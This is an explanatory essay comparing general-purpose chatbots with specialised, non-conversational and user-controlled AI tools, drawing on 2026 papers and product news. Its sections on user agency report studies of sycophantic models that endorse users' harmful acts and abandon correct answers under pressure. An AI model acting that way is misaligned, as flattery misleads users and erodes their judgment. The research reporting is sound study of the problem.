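# Specialised and user-controlled AI tools as alternatives to the general-purpose chatbot

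## What a general-purpose chatbot is and what the alternatives are

A general-purpose chatbot takes almost any request in ordinary conversation and answers as a single assistant. People use the same chat window to fix a spreadsheet formula and to ask about a rash. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and together they had billions of monthly users by late 2025.

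AI also comes in many other forms. Some programs only predict the shapes of proteins, some answer only from a chosen set of documents, and hobbyists run language models on their own computers. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the industry has converged too far on the chatbot and should put more effort into task-specific tools and more varied designs. They are concerned with user agency, which is people's capacity to direct their use of an AI system, judge its results and shape the terms on which companies build and offer it.

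The debate is needlessly hard to follow because "chatbot" refers to four things at once: a model, an interface, a product's scope and an assistant's character. A designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

### Model, interface, scope and character

The model is the mathematical core, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output, and it has no user interface of its own. The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems and gives different duties to the companies that provide them. Under recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The boundary is less settled than this suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that most frameworks define "AI system" with some care but "AI model"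 only sparsely, often just by reference to systems.

The interface is what a person sees and operates, and chat is one kind among several. Chat windows copy features of human conversation such as turn-taking and pacing, including artificial "thinking" delays. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that this imitation hides the machine process behind the reply. A person could also operate the same model through a form or a slider.

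Scope is the range of jobs that a product takes on. The European Commission defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker markets it. Recital 100, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100*, sets a separate test for a system that contains such a model, which counts as general-purpose when it has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". An insurer can therefore take a model that also writes sonnets and build a product that handles only claims. The restriction may not hold firmly, however, because an instruction to discuss only claims leaves the model's other abilities in place.

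Character covers the assistant's tone, values and preferences. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the result of design decisions, from the choice of training data to the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Most popular chatbots have much the same friendly, helpful character. Anthropic describes the character it wants at length in *Claude's constitution*, which applies to its general-access models. The company notes there that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit this description.

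A language model starts without a settled character. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and the resulting "base model" will continue a legal brief as readily as a forum quarrel. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually comes next. Developers train the model further on curated conversations in which an assistant answers well. People then rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. Some companies also train the model to follow a written set of principles. Once the product is running, standing instructions called a system prompt, which users usually cannot see, shape its answers further. Users can often add their own instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on these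 from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for most paying subscribers (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

Lu and colleagues also tested how firmly training fixes the assistant's character. They asked three open-weight models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3), whose weights anyone can download, to answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to leviathan. They recorded the models' internal activity and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. "Generalist" was one of the roles closest to the assistant. When the researchers pushed the internal activity away from that end, the models took on other identities more readily. Conversation alone could have a similar effect. Emotional disclosures and questions about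 the model's own nature drew the models out of the assistant character, while coding and other bounded tasks kept them in it. These models are older and weaker than the ones behind today's leading products, so the details may not carry over. Still, the work suggests that the familiar assistant is one trained character among many that a single model can produce, and that a product with a different voice, or several, does not need a new model.

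### Four choices

Alternatives to the general-purpose chatbot differ from it on four choices, the most obvious of which is broad or narrow scope. A specialised tool is any AI product for one domain or task, but these tools are built in quite different ways. A *specialised product on a general model* adds sources, instructions and an interface to a large general language model. One example is ChatGPT for Clinicians. Since September 2026, its American users have been able to add nine read-only apps that search public sources such as clinical trials and medication information. A *task-specific model* turns one kind of input into one kind of output, such as an amino-acid sequence into a protein structure, and has no wider abilities for a product to restrict.

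An AI tool can also use controls other than conversation. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues suggest sliders, rule editors, interactive simulations and structured queries, with typed language kept as a supplement.

Control can lie with the vendor, with the user, or at many points in between. ChatGPT's custom GPTs gave users a fair amount of control by letting them set up and share their own versions of the assistant with reusable instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to move them to plugins, on a timetable it will set. A vendor can't retire a model that a user has already downloaded. The user can also get at the model's internals, which the experiments of Lu and colleagues depended on.

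The remaining choice is between one voice and several. A multi-persona interface shows several distinct AI voices at once and leaves the user to weigh them. People easily confuse it with a multi-agent system, in which several AI processes divide up a job. For example, an October 2026 update to ChatGPT's GPT-6 Pro model runs several agents in parallel and lets the user inspect each one's work. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues would not count that as plural, because their test is whether the user sees more than one perspective.

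The table places five systems on these choices.

| System | Scope | How people work with it | Who controls it | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Broad | Conversation, with some interactive elements | OpenAI; users can add instructions | One |
| OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors | Narrow: clinical medicine | Conversation | The vendor | One |
| NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents | Any subject, within the sources the user uploads | Source list, citations and chat | Google; the user picks the sources | One in written answers |
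| AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model | One task | Sequence in, structure out | DeepMind trained it; laboratories can run released versions | None |
| An open-weight model at home | Broad | Usually a chat window, though the user can attach something else | The user | One by default; the user can set up more |

OpenEvidence is both specialised and a chatbot, since a doctor types a question and reads an answer. A model run at home is under its user's control and is about as general in scope as ChatGPT. Only AlphaFold involves no conversation, and it needs none because its input and output have a fixed form. NotebookLM is hard to classify because it will discuss any subject, provided the user supplies the documents.

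Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues use "chatbot" to mean only general-purpose products, excluding customer-service bots and domain assistants that need expert knowledge and preserve existing workflows. Yet part of their complaint is about the exchange itself, in which a person asks a question and gets back one authoritative-sounding answer, and a specialist chatbot can work the same way. The first remedy they propose, "task-specific, non-conversational AI systems", both narrows the scope and removes the chat window, so the success of such a tool would not show which change had helped.

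### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People could converse with computers long before today's models made it useful. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their words back into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, but people responded as if it did, even when they knew how simple the program was. This troubled Weizenbaum, who wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". Researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

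For a long time afterwards, conversation remained a minor part of AI. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues point to the specialised, non-conversational systems that did much of AI's practical work, such as AlphaFold and the weather model FourCastNet. Companies that used conversational software mostly limited it to narrow tasks such as customer service. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues trace today's chatbot to those bots, and to help desks, messaging apps and search engines, where a person enters a query and expects a finished reply. They contrast this with multiplayer online games, whose players take different roles and rewrite parts of the interface for themselves.

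ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, combined a general language model with a messaging window and a single helpful character. A slider has to adjust a known quantity, and a product that accepts any request has no fixed task around which to design such controls. A text box works tolerably well for everything, and people can ask a question without first learning a specialist program. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues describe one of the sharpest turns towards a single style of interaction in recent computing, and a decline in specialised systems. User numbers support the first claim. For the second, they don't compare the number of specialised systems before and after 2022, and such systems could lose public attention while laboratories and weather services keep using them.

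### Products in late 2026

OpenAI started adding to the chat window almost immediately. Gizmodo's *'Chat Is Dead'* lists third-party plugins in March 2023, which did not last, and a second attempt, called Apps, in October 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent, a system that carries out a task in steps rather than only replying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says it combines ChatGPT with two other earlier products, one that operated websites and one that did research.

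In June 2026 OpenAI's plans became more drastic. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting an overhaul because 'Chat is dead'*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company would turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" built around agents and coding tools. The phrase "Chat is dead" came from a senior OpenAI employee whom the newspaper did not name. Thibault Sottiaux, the chief product officer, described a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT*. OpenAI also had a commercial motive because, according to Gizmodo, agents and coding tools bring in more revenue than chat.

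OpenAI released the new version in stages over the following months, according to its release notes. On 9 July it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or website, and combined it with the chat product and Codex, its coding tool, in one desktop app. On 7 October it added what it calls Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT answer with a diagram, a side-by-side comparison or a working calculator where text would work less well.

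The biggest departure was Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September. A Dot is an agent that keeps running between conversations and has its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects it to apps and sets limits on what it may do on its own. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, saw it as part of a wider shift from talking with AI to sending it off to do things. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that a Dot must get permission before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software. Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct compete for the same customers.

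On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended the service to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that since November Dots have sent different tasks to different models to save computing power. A user who deals with one named assistant may therefore be using several models.

The senior employee's phrase is an exaggeration. Chat is no longer the whole product, but people still assign work to a Dot by message, and since late October some American subscribers have been able to do so by text from their phones. Intelligent UI's calculators and comparisons also appear inside a conversation.

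During 2026 ChatGPT added sections for medical records and bank accounts, along with restaurant bookings and flashcards, each of which might once have been a separate specialised app. Agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, but the distinctions drawn above still apply to them. The European Commission takes a similar view in law, holding that the existing rules on models and systems cover agents because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some form of interface. OpenAI is moving away from conversation, as its critics wanted, but also towards greater generality, which they did not want. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues hoped for many separate tools that people pick up deliberately for a defined job, whereas a Dot keeps working on whichever accounts its owner has connected, even after the owner stops typing.

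## The argument that one general chatbot weakens its users' agency

The case for many deliberate tools depends on the claim that people who use AI mostly through a general chatbot lose some control over what they learn and decide, even though the product seems to let them do anything. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues made this argument in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their position paper draws on other researchers' findings and includes no experiment.

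The paper applies the term "user agency" to communities as well as individuals. One person can direct an AI system and judge its results, but it takes a workforce, a town or a parliament to shape the terms on which companies build and offer it. The paper discusses this separately as collective agency. A product can do well on individual agency but badly on collective agency. For example, a clear, checkable medical form might run on servers whose location local residents had no chance to oppose.

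For the individual, the argument concerns three properties of the interaction. Breadth of choice is the range of answers and viewpoints the user receives. Transparency is how far the user can see where an answer came from and what it left out. Contestability is how easily the user can question, check and overturn an answer. The argument includes no way to score these properties, which matters later because a tool can be strong on one and weak on another.

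### How one answer could cost a user control

At first sight a general chatbot gives people plenty of agency. They can ask for anything in their own words, and ask again if they dislike the reply. The authors call this an illusion, and their reasons make up an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Chat products give one fluent answer and hide how they arrived at that selection.
2. A single answer narrows the user's choices, and the friendly exchange discourages challenge.
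3. Habit and pressure at work deepen people's reliance.
4. Specialised tools mostly lack these features.
5. A varied set of tools therefore preserves agency better than one general chatbot.

The first premise rests on a comparison with search. A search engine returns links to sources that often disagree, whereas a chatbot gives one reply containing a selection of facts and views, and the user can't see what was left out. Trying a rival chatbot may not help much, because different models often give similar answers.

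The second argument concerns how chatbots converse. They tend to end a reply by suggesting next steps, so the user picks one without being prompted to ask whether the answer was right. A user who wants a competing view has to think of asking for it and work out how to phrase the request.

According to this argument, people who get used to finished answers gradually lose skill. Employers encourage this reliance when they reward staff for using AI as much as possible, whether or not the work improves, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". People who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field may also still trust it in fields they don't know, a habit known as Gell-Mann amnesia.

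The fourth premise is modelled on older software. A spreadsheet's formulas show the assumptions behind its totals. Someone who uses a tool for one defined job still has to frame the problem and interpret the result, so they do the reasoning themselves.

### A tenant's deposit

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting, and the tenant wants to know whether this is legal. The tenant could use a chatbot, a search engine or a form-based legal tool to find out.

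The chatbot replies in three clear paragraphs that landlords can't usually charge for ordinary wear, and offers to draft a letter. The reply gives one reading of the law and may omit a local rule or the landlord's best argument, and the tenant would have no sign that anything was missing. Links to sources help, but they don't show why the chatbot used those sources and not others. The tenant can object in plain words at any point, but only if they already suspect something is wrong.

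The search engine offers the widest choice of the three. It brings up government guidance and pages from a tenants' union, a landlords' association and several law firms looking for clients. Each page has a visible author with a fairly obvious interest, although the ranking is as opaque as a chatbot's selection. The tenant can check one page against another, but this takes an evening of reading, and they must then apply the rules to their own case without help.

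With the legal tool, the tenant enters the date they moved out, the size of the deposit and each deduction. The tool applies a fixed rule, displays it, and fills in a claim letter. If it is well designed, this is the most transparent option, and the tenant can change a date and see how the result changes. But it offers only the route its designers chose. If a burst pipe ruined the paint and the form has no field for that, the tenant cannot raise it.

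None of the three options is best on every property. The form is weakest on breadth of choice, the first property on which the authors fault chatbots. This matters very little for a tenant with a typical case but a great deal for one with an unusual case.

### Nine harms and four remedies

An appendix to the paper rates five types of system on nine kinds of harm. "Chatbots of any kind" includes old rule-based ones, and "task-specific AI" means narrow, non-conversational systems such as AlphaFold. "Strong" means a primary or strong association, "partial" means one that holds in part or in some contexts, and "little" means the harm largely does not apply.

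| Harm | AI in general | Language models | Chatbots of any kind | Language-model chatbots | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss from handing over thinking | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| False or misleading information | Partial | Strong | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Reduced agency and autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
| Relational and social harm | Little | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
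| New means of harm, such as deepfakes | Little | Strong | Little | Strong | Little |
| Economic and labour harm | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Concentrated power and lock-in | Strong | Partial | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Environmental and infrastructure costs | Strong | Strong | Little | Strong | Partial |
| Systems that are hard to inspect or challenge | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |

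Language-model chatbots are the only type to get the highest mark in every row. But the marks are the authors' own judgment, and the authors describe no procedure for choosing them, so another group could reasonably fill in the table differently.

Even taken at face value, the ratings support a narrower claim than the one the authors make. Seven of the nine harms also get the highest rating for AI in general, for language models without a chat window, or for both. The other two, reduced agency and relational harm, get it only for language-model chatbots. If a company replaced its chat windows with forms but kept the same models, five of the nine harms would still get the highest rating. The table also has no column for products in between, such as a medical chatbot like OpenEvidence or a legal form that runs on a general language model.

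The authors propose four remedies and match them to three places where harm can arise: the model, the interface and the deployment (the infrastructure, labour and economic power behind a product). Their first remedy is task-specific AI without conversation. Their examples include sliders, rule editors, cheap open-source robots that people can program themselves, and Anthropic's Claude Design, in which the user edits a generated canvas directly.

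The second is modular infrastructure. Developers would split AI into components with defined inputs and outputs, and users or institutions would assemble them for their own purposes. An auditor could test each part separately, and a hospital could replace a part that performed badly without changing the rest or depending on a single vendor.

A third remedy is to improve the chatbot so that it gives several answers to questions with no single right answer, shows its reasons and sources, and blocks harmful images more strictly. The last remedy is policy, including public purchasing rules and labour and environmental law.

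The paper says the first remedy avoids the opacity of models "by design". That is hard to reconcile with AlphaFold, a neural network whose internal workings are hard to interpret, or with the paper's own table, which marks task-specific AI as partly hard to inspect and challenge. The third remedy is also a large concession, because if a better chatbot can restore choice and contestability, part of the fault lies in how companies now build chatbots rather than in conversation as such.

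### How well the premises hold

The first premise has become outdated faster than the others. The leading assistants now search the web and link to their sources, and any of them will set out three options or argue the landlord's side on request. ChatGPT's Intelligent UI can also show the options side by side. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues anticipate part of this, warning that references can contain errors that are hard to spot and that users may take their presence as a sign that someone has already done the checking. Yet they praise NotebookLM for its inline citations, even though it also answers in fluent prose. One possible justification is that NotebookLM's users choose the documents themselves and so know what an answer draws on. An option that appears only on request is also less useful than one that appears by default, because the people who most need a second view are the least likely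 to ask for it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, offers evidence on whether a chatbot discourages users from challenging what it tells them. The researchers used AI classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The term means the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In the 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's moral judgment, users very often asked outright for a moral verdict ("am I wrong?") and rarely disputed the one they got. But the classifiers selected these conversations partly because the users were deferring, so the sample can't show how often people in general fail to push back.

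When users do push back, the chatbot may give in. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, different personalities by changing only its system prompt. In one test of 3,160 trials, the model answered a question and a simulated user then repeatedly pressed it towards a different or wrong answer. With no special instructions, the model ended on a correct answer 59.6% of the time. The figure was 81.9% for an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% for a strongly flattering one. On ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, every version scored 53% or 54%.

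This complicates the complaint about contestability. The tenant might easily get a chatbot to agree that landlords must return every deposit within two days, but if the chatbot gives in to any objection, the tenant learns nothing from changing its answer. Users need a system that changes its answer only when the objection is good. Naveed and Fain got closer to that with a paragraph of instructions, which changed the product's character, in the terms set out earlier, but left its chat window and broad scope as they were.

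The premise combines habit and pressure, which are separate. An employer can reward staff for using a specialised tool as readily as for using a chatbot, so pressure at work has little to do with whether a tool is general or conversational. Gell-Mann amnesia is a better argument for narrow tools, because trust can spread across subjects only in a product that covers many of them. Someone who trusts a deposit calculator can't go on to ask it about divorce. The paper makes a similar point about people who start with homework help and move on to discussing their mental health in the same window.

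Data from Sharma and colleagues give this some support. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up roughly 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. The product was the same throughout, so the topic evidently matters a lot. A specialised relationship coach would deal almost entirely with the riskiest topics, which a specialised coding tool would avoid.

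The fourth premise is the least secure. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues exclude specialised chatbots, so they never test it on a domain assistant that answers in one confident voice. They do say that carefully designed mental-health chatbots can bring limited benefits when they have a narrow scope, an established therapeutic method and clear boundaries. In that example, the narrow scope protects users even though the tool is still conversational.

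The paper's own evidence also includes specialised tools that do serious damage, such as "nudification" websites, where someone uploads a photograph of a person and receives a fake nude image. Such a site performs one task, needs no conversation, and gives its operator a great deal of control over somebody else's likeness. It is a specialised tool by the definition used here, yet the paper's table lists new means of harm as largely not applicable to task-specific AI.

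Several of the harms the paper lists come from the models or the industry rather than from the chatbot itself. Deepfakes require an image or video model, and one of the paper's examples, pictures of migrants that French parties circulated before the 2024 elections, came from Midjourney, an image generator. The paper does argue that ordinary language lets people without technical skill make such material. The harms of data centres are harder to attribute to chatbots. The paper cites an estimate that American data centres imposed $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023, but those buildings also serve video, online shops and every other kind of AI. It grants that rising electricity bills are not unique to chatbots, and that modular and task-specific systems would reproduce the same harms if they depended on the same concentrated computing power, data and labour. A varied set of tools therefore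 does not by itself restore the collective part of agency.

The conclusion also leaves out what people gain. A general assistant lets someone who can't program write a small program, and helps someone with poor English understand a court letter. The authors define agency in terms of directing AI systems and their results. In the everyday sense, agency also includes being able to act at all, and a person who could not previously contest a deposit has gained some. The authors acknowledge that conversation helps some disabled people, language learners and others who find ordinary software difficult, and say they object to the chatbot's monopoly, not its existence. This position is more defensible than the five-step argument because it asks for alternatives alongside the general assistant. It also fits the tenant's situation, since someone who does not know the term for their problem, or that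 a tool for it exists, may need a general assistant to find the specialised one.

### The objection that people like their chatbots

One objection to this argument is that choosing a chatbot is itself an exercise of agency, if agency means directing one's own affairs. Hundreds of millions of people use these products every week, and outside work few of them have to. On this view, critics who want to steer people elsewhere are putting their own preferences ahead of users' preferences. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues respond with two studies in which users gave high ratings to AI that served them badly.

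Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 models on three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases.

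Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who chatted with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so they liked it partly because they misjudged what it was doing, which weakens the appeal to free choice.

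The experiments had no neutral condition, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants compared an AI that approved of them with one that disapproved, so it is not surprising that they preferred approval. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they write that users rated agreeable models above "baseline models". Tappin (2026) raises a related objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* He argues that to know whether sycophantic AI harms people, researchers must compare it with whatever it replaces, which for the average person is probably not Reddit, an advice columnist or an AI instructed to condemn them. For many people, it might be a loyal friend or nobody.

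The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, are also old now. Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. The behaviour has not gone away, however. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

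Naveed and Fain made the missing comparison with an ordinary assistant. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, while trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The two flattering versions did no better than the default, which already sided with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement itself or the way it expressed it. In a separate experiment on writing emails, the finished emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback.

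The other study in the reply, by Sharma and colleagues, analysed a main sample of 1.5 million conversations and more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average for all rated conversations. The study used that average for comparison, not a separate "baseline helpful assistant" as Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues state. It is not known how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the main sample, or about one in 1,300 conversations.

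Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). They gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings therefore seem to be a fair guide to harms only when people notice them, so a chatbot's popularity does not prove that it serves its users well.

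This evidence does much less to show that the chat format is at fault, because neither study compared a chatbot with a form, a search engine or any other specialised tool. Some of the results from Cheng and colleagues even suggest that it isn't. Participants who read a single reply shifted their judgments more than those who held a conversation, although the readers were considering imaginary disputes rather than their own. The content of the replies changed participants' judgments. A warm, human-like style had no more effect than a machine-like one, and it made no difference whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply. A specialised advice tool without a chat window could give the same flattering answers.

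People also differ in which AI they prefer when they can compare several. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI more often said that it gave objective advice. A product with one default character would therefore have given more than four in ten of these people something other than their first choice.

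## Conversation compared with purpose-built controls

Some experiments, unlike the studies of flattering chatbots, compare a chat window with other ways of using the same model. Only the interface changes, so any difference in results comes from the interface.

To control a system through its interface, a user first has to turn an intention into something the system accepts. Designers call the difficulty of doing this the gulf of execution. The user then has to work out what the system did and whether it was right, and this difficulty is called the gulf of evaluation. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to chat. Someone who wants a slightly shorter text can only ask for it with vague phrases such as "more concise", and after ten replies can hardly tell which instruction caused which change. A better model can help by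 guessing well what the user wants, but users can't easily compare two drafts unless the interface provides a place to do so.

### Direct manipulation

Some forty years ago the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation for a style of software that was replacing typed commands. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lists his three principles. The object the user cares about stays on the screen, ideally in its final form. The user acts on it by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons, without learning a command syntax. Each action is small and quick, its effect is visible at once, and the user can reverse it.

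A word processor meets all three when someone selects a sentence, makes it bold and then presses Undo. A basic chat window meets them poorly, because the text being revised moves up the screen with every reply and the user has to describe each change in words.

Good controls also show what a tool can do. Designers call such a signal an affordance. A slider, for example, shows that a property can be adjusted, in which direction, and within what limits.

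### Wattenberger's case against the chatbot

In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* (2023), the designer and developer Amelia Wattenberger criticised chat interfaces for not showing users what they can do. A glove's shape and material make its purpose clear, she wrote, but a chat box looks the same as a search box or a credit card field. Each user has to find out alone what works.

She also objected to retyping the background that makes up much of a prompt and rarely changes, such as who the user is and who will read the text. A designer could turn this background into settings, as her own prototypes did. Her writing tool had controls for the type and feel of the writing, and her software documentation assistant had sliders for tailoring answers to the person asking.

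To show how hard it is to compare revisions, she gave ChatGPT a paragraph from Thoreau's *Walden*. She asked it to improve the text and then to make the language more active, and got two complete rewrites. She had to scroll back and forth and read line by line to see what had changed. She also argued that chat forces people to keep switching between making something and judging it, whereas a painter chooses when to step back from the canvas.

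Products have since addressed part of this. Assistants now store standing instructions, and workspaces such as Claude's Artifacts keep a document or chart in view. Wattenberger conceded that the answer might be chatbots with more controls and information, and vendors have largely taken that approach.

### One paragraph, adjusted both ways

Suppose the tenant with the withheld deposit has drafted a letter whose main paragraph is too stiff and about twice as long as it should be.

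In a chat window, the tenant types "make this friendlier and shorter", and a new paragraph appears under the old one. It is friendly but far too short. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants similarly wanted half the length and got a fifth. The tenant asks for "a bit longer, same tone" and gets a third version of about the right length. The model has rewritten everything without marking the changes, so the tenant has to reread the paragraph to check that it still gives the date of the landlord's inspection. The tenant's only decisions are what to ask for and how strongly to put it. To go back, they scroll up and copy an earlier version, or ask for it again. The rejected versions stay in the conversation, where they can influence later replies.

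On a screen with sliders, the paragraph stays in place beside one slider for warmth and another for length, each with sample text for both ends of its scale. The tenant drags the length slider halfway down, waits a few seconds, and sees the new paragraph with additions and deletions highlighted. The inspection date has been deleted, so the tenant moves the slider up until it comes back, then tries a little more warmth. These decisions are about amount, and the tenant makes them by looking at the results. One click resets the sliders. But the tenant needs words to explain that the landlord is a family friend, or to ask for a sentence about the broken boiler.

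### Experiments that change only the interface

Masson and colleagues tested how much it helps users to select the part they want changed. They had 12 people edit text, code and simple drawings with GPT-3.5, using both a copy of ChatGPT's chat window and their own program, DirectGPT, which let people select a word or shape and type an instruction that applied only to it. Tasks took 56 seconds on average with DirectGPT, against 1 minute 57 seconds by chat, and needed about half as many prompts. People also judged their DirectGPT results closer to the target, rating them 4.84 on a five-point scale, against 3.89 for chat.

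DirectGPT's advantage came partly from asking the model to rewrite only the selected words and putting the answer back in their place, so the rest of the text couldn't change. In chat, the rest stays the same only if the model follows an instruction to leave it alone, and one participant said checking this was "basically impossible".

For code, participants thought DirectGPT and chat got them about equally close to the target. Programmers can refer precisely to part of a program with a phrase such as "the first inner loop", but the words in a long paragraph have no such names. The tasks also suited DirectGPT because three-quarters of them were edits to particular elements. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The researchers acknowledge that its misunderstandings hurt chat more than DirectGPT, so a current model would probably narrow the gap.

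Tone and style are harder to point at. Zhang and colleagues let people turn phrases in their own prompts into controls, so that "funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter and a request for a table an on-off switch. Users can also highlight the words in the draft that a control influenced. Twelve people tried to produce drafts that each met four set targets. They met an average of 3.61 with the controls and 3.31 by typing alone, a modest gain. Their ratings on seven-point scales rose much more, from 4.08 to 6.25 for sense of control and from 3.25 to 6.25 for understanding how changes to a prompt affected the output.

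Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, left the choice of controls mostly to the software. Their program has a model write 30 versions of a text, records its internal activity for each, and finds up to three directions in which the versions differ most. A second model compares samples from the two ends of each direction and gives it a label, such as "formality", which becomes the name of a slider. Moving the sliders changes the model's activity as it writes:

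h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, a list of numbers, and h′ is the altered state. Each v is one of the directions, and each α is the position of a slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of h, keeps the change in proportion to the state. With every slider at zero, the model writes normally.

Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by chat, using the same small open-weight model. A task took 3.22 minutes with sliders and 5.72 by chat. The median rating for effort was 2 out of 7 with sliders and 6 by chat, and people felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen of the 16 indicated that they would not have come up with these changes if they had had to write a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no word for this, and liked the effect of a slider labelled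 "Dissonance".

Yet only nine of the 16 participants felt more in control with the sliders, and the group split evenly on which interface they would use for their own writing. Some who preferred chat valued being able to explain exactly what they wanted. The full slider program also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders in that half of the experiment, which may have made the program less appealing. Even so, a tool can evidently save people effort without making them feel more in control.

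Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did feel more in control, perhaps because they kept typing and chose which phrases became controls, while DimSteer's users mostly worked with what the software had found. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies are small and differ in other ways.

Sliders are also less exact than they look. DimSteer's users gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that a slider changed only what its label described. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study had to push some sliders to the maximum before understanding what the positions in between meant.

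A chatbot could offer some of the same help by suggesting ways to revise a draft. In a small side test, Mallavarapu and Gu had GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model, propose its own style controls for four of the texts. Eight new participants, who saw only the labels, judged 84% of Luna's labels useful, against 81% of DimSteer's. DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unanticipated (29% against 17%).

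### The study of cognitive load

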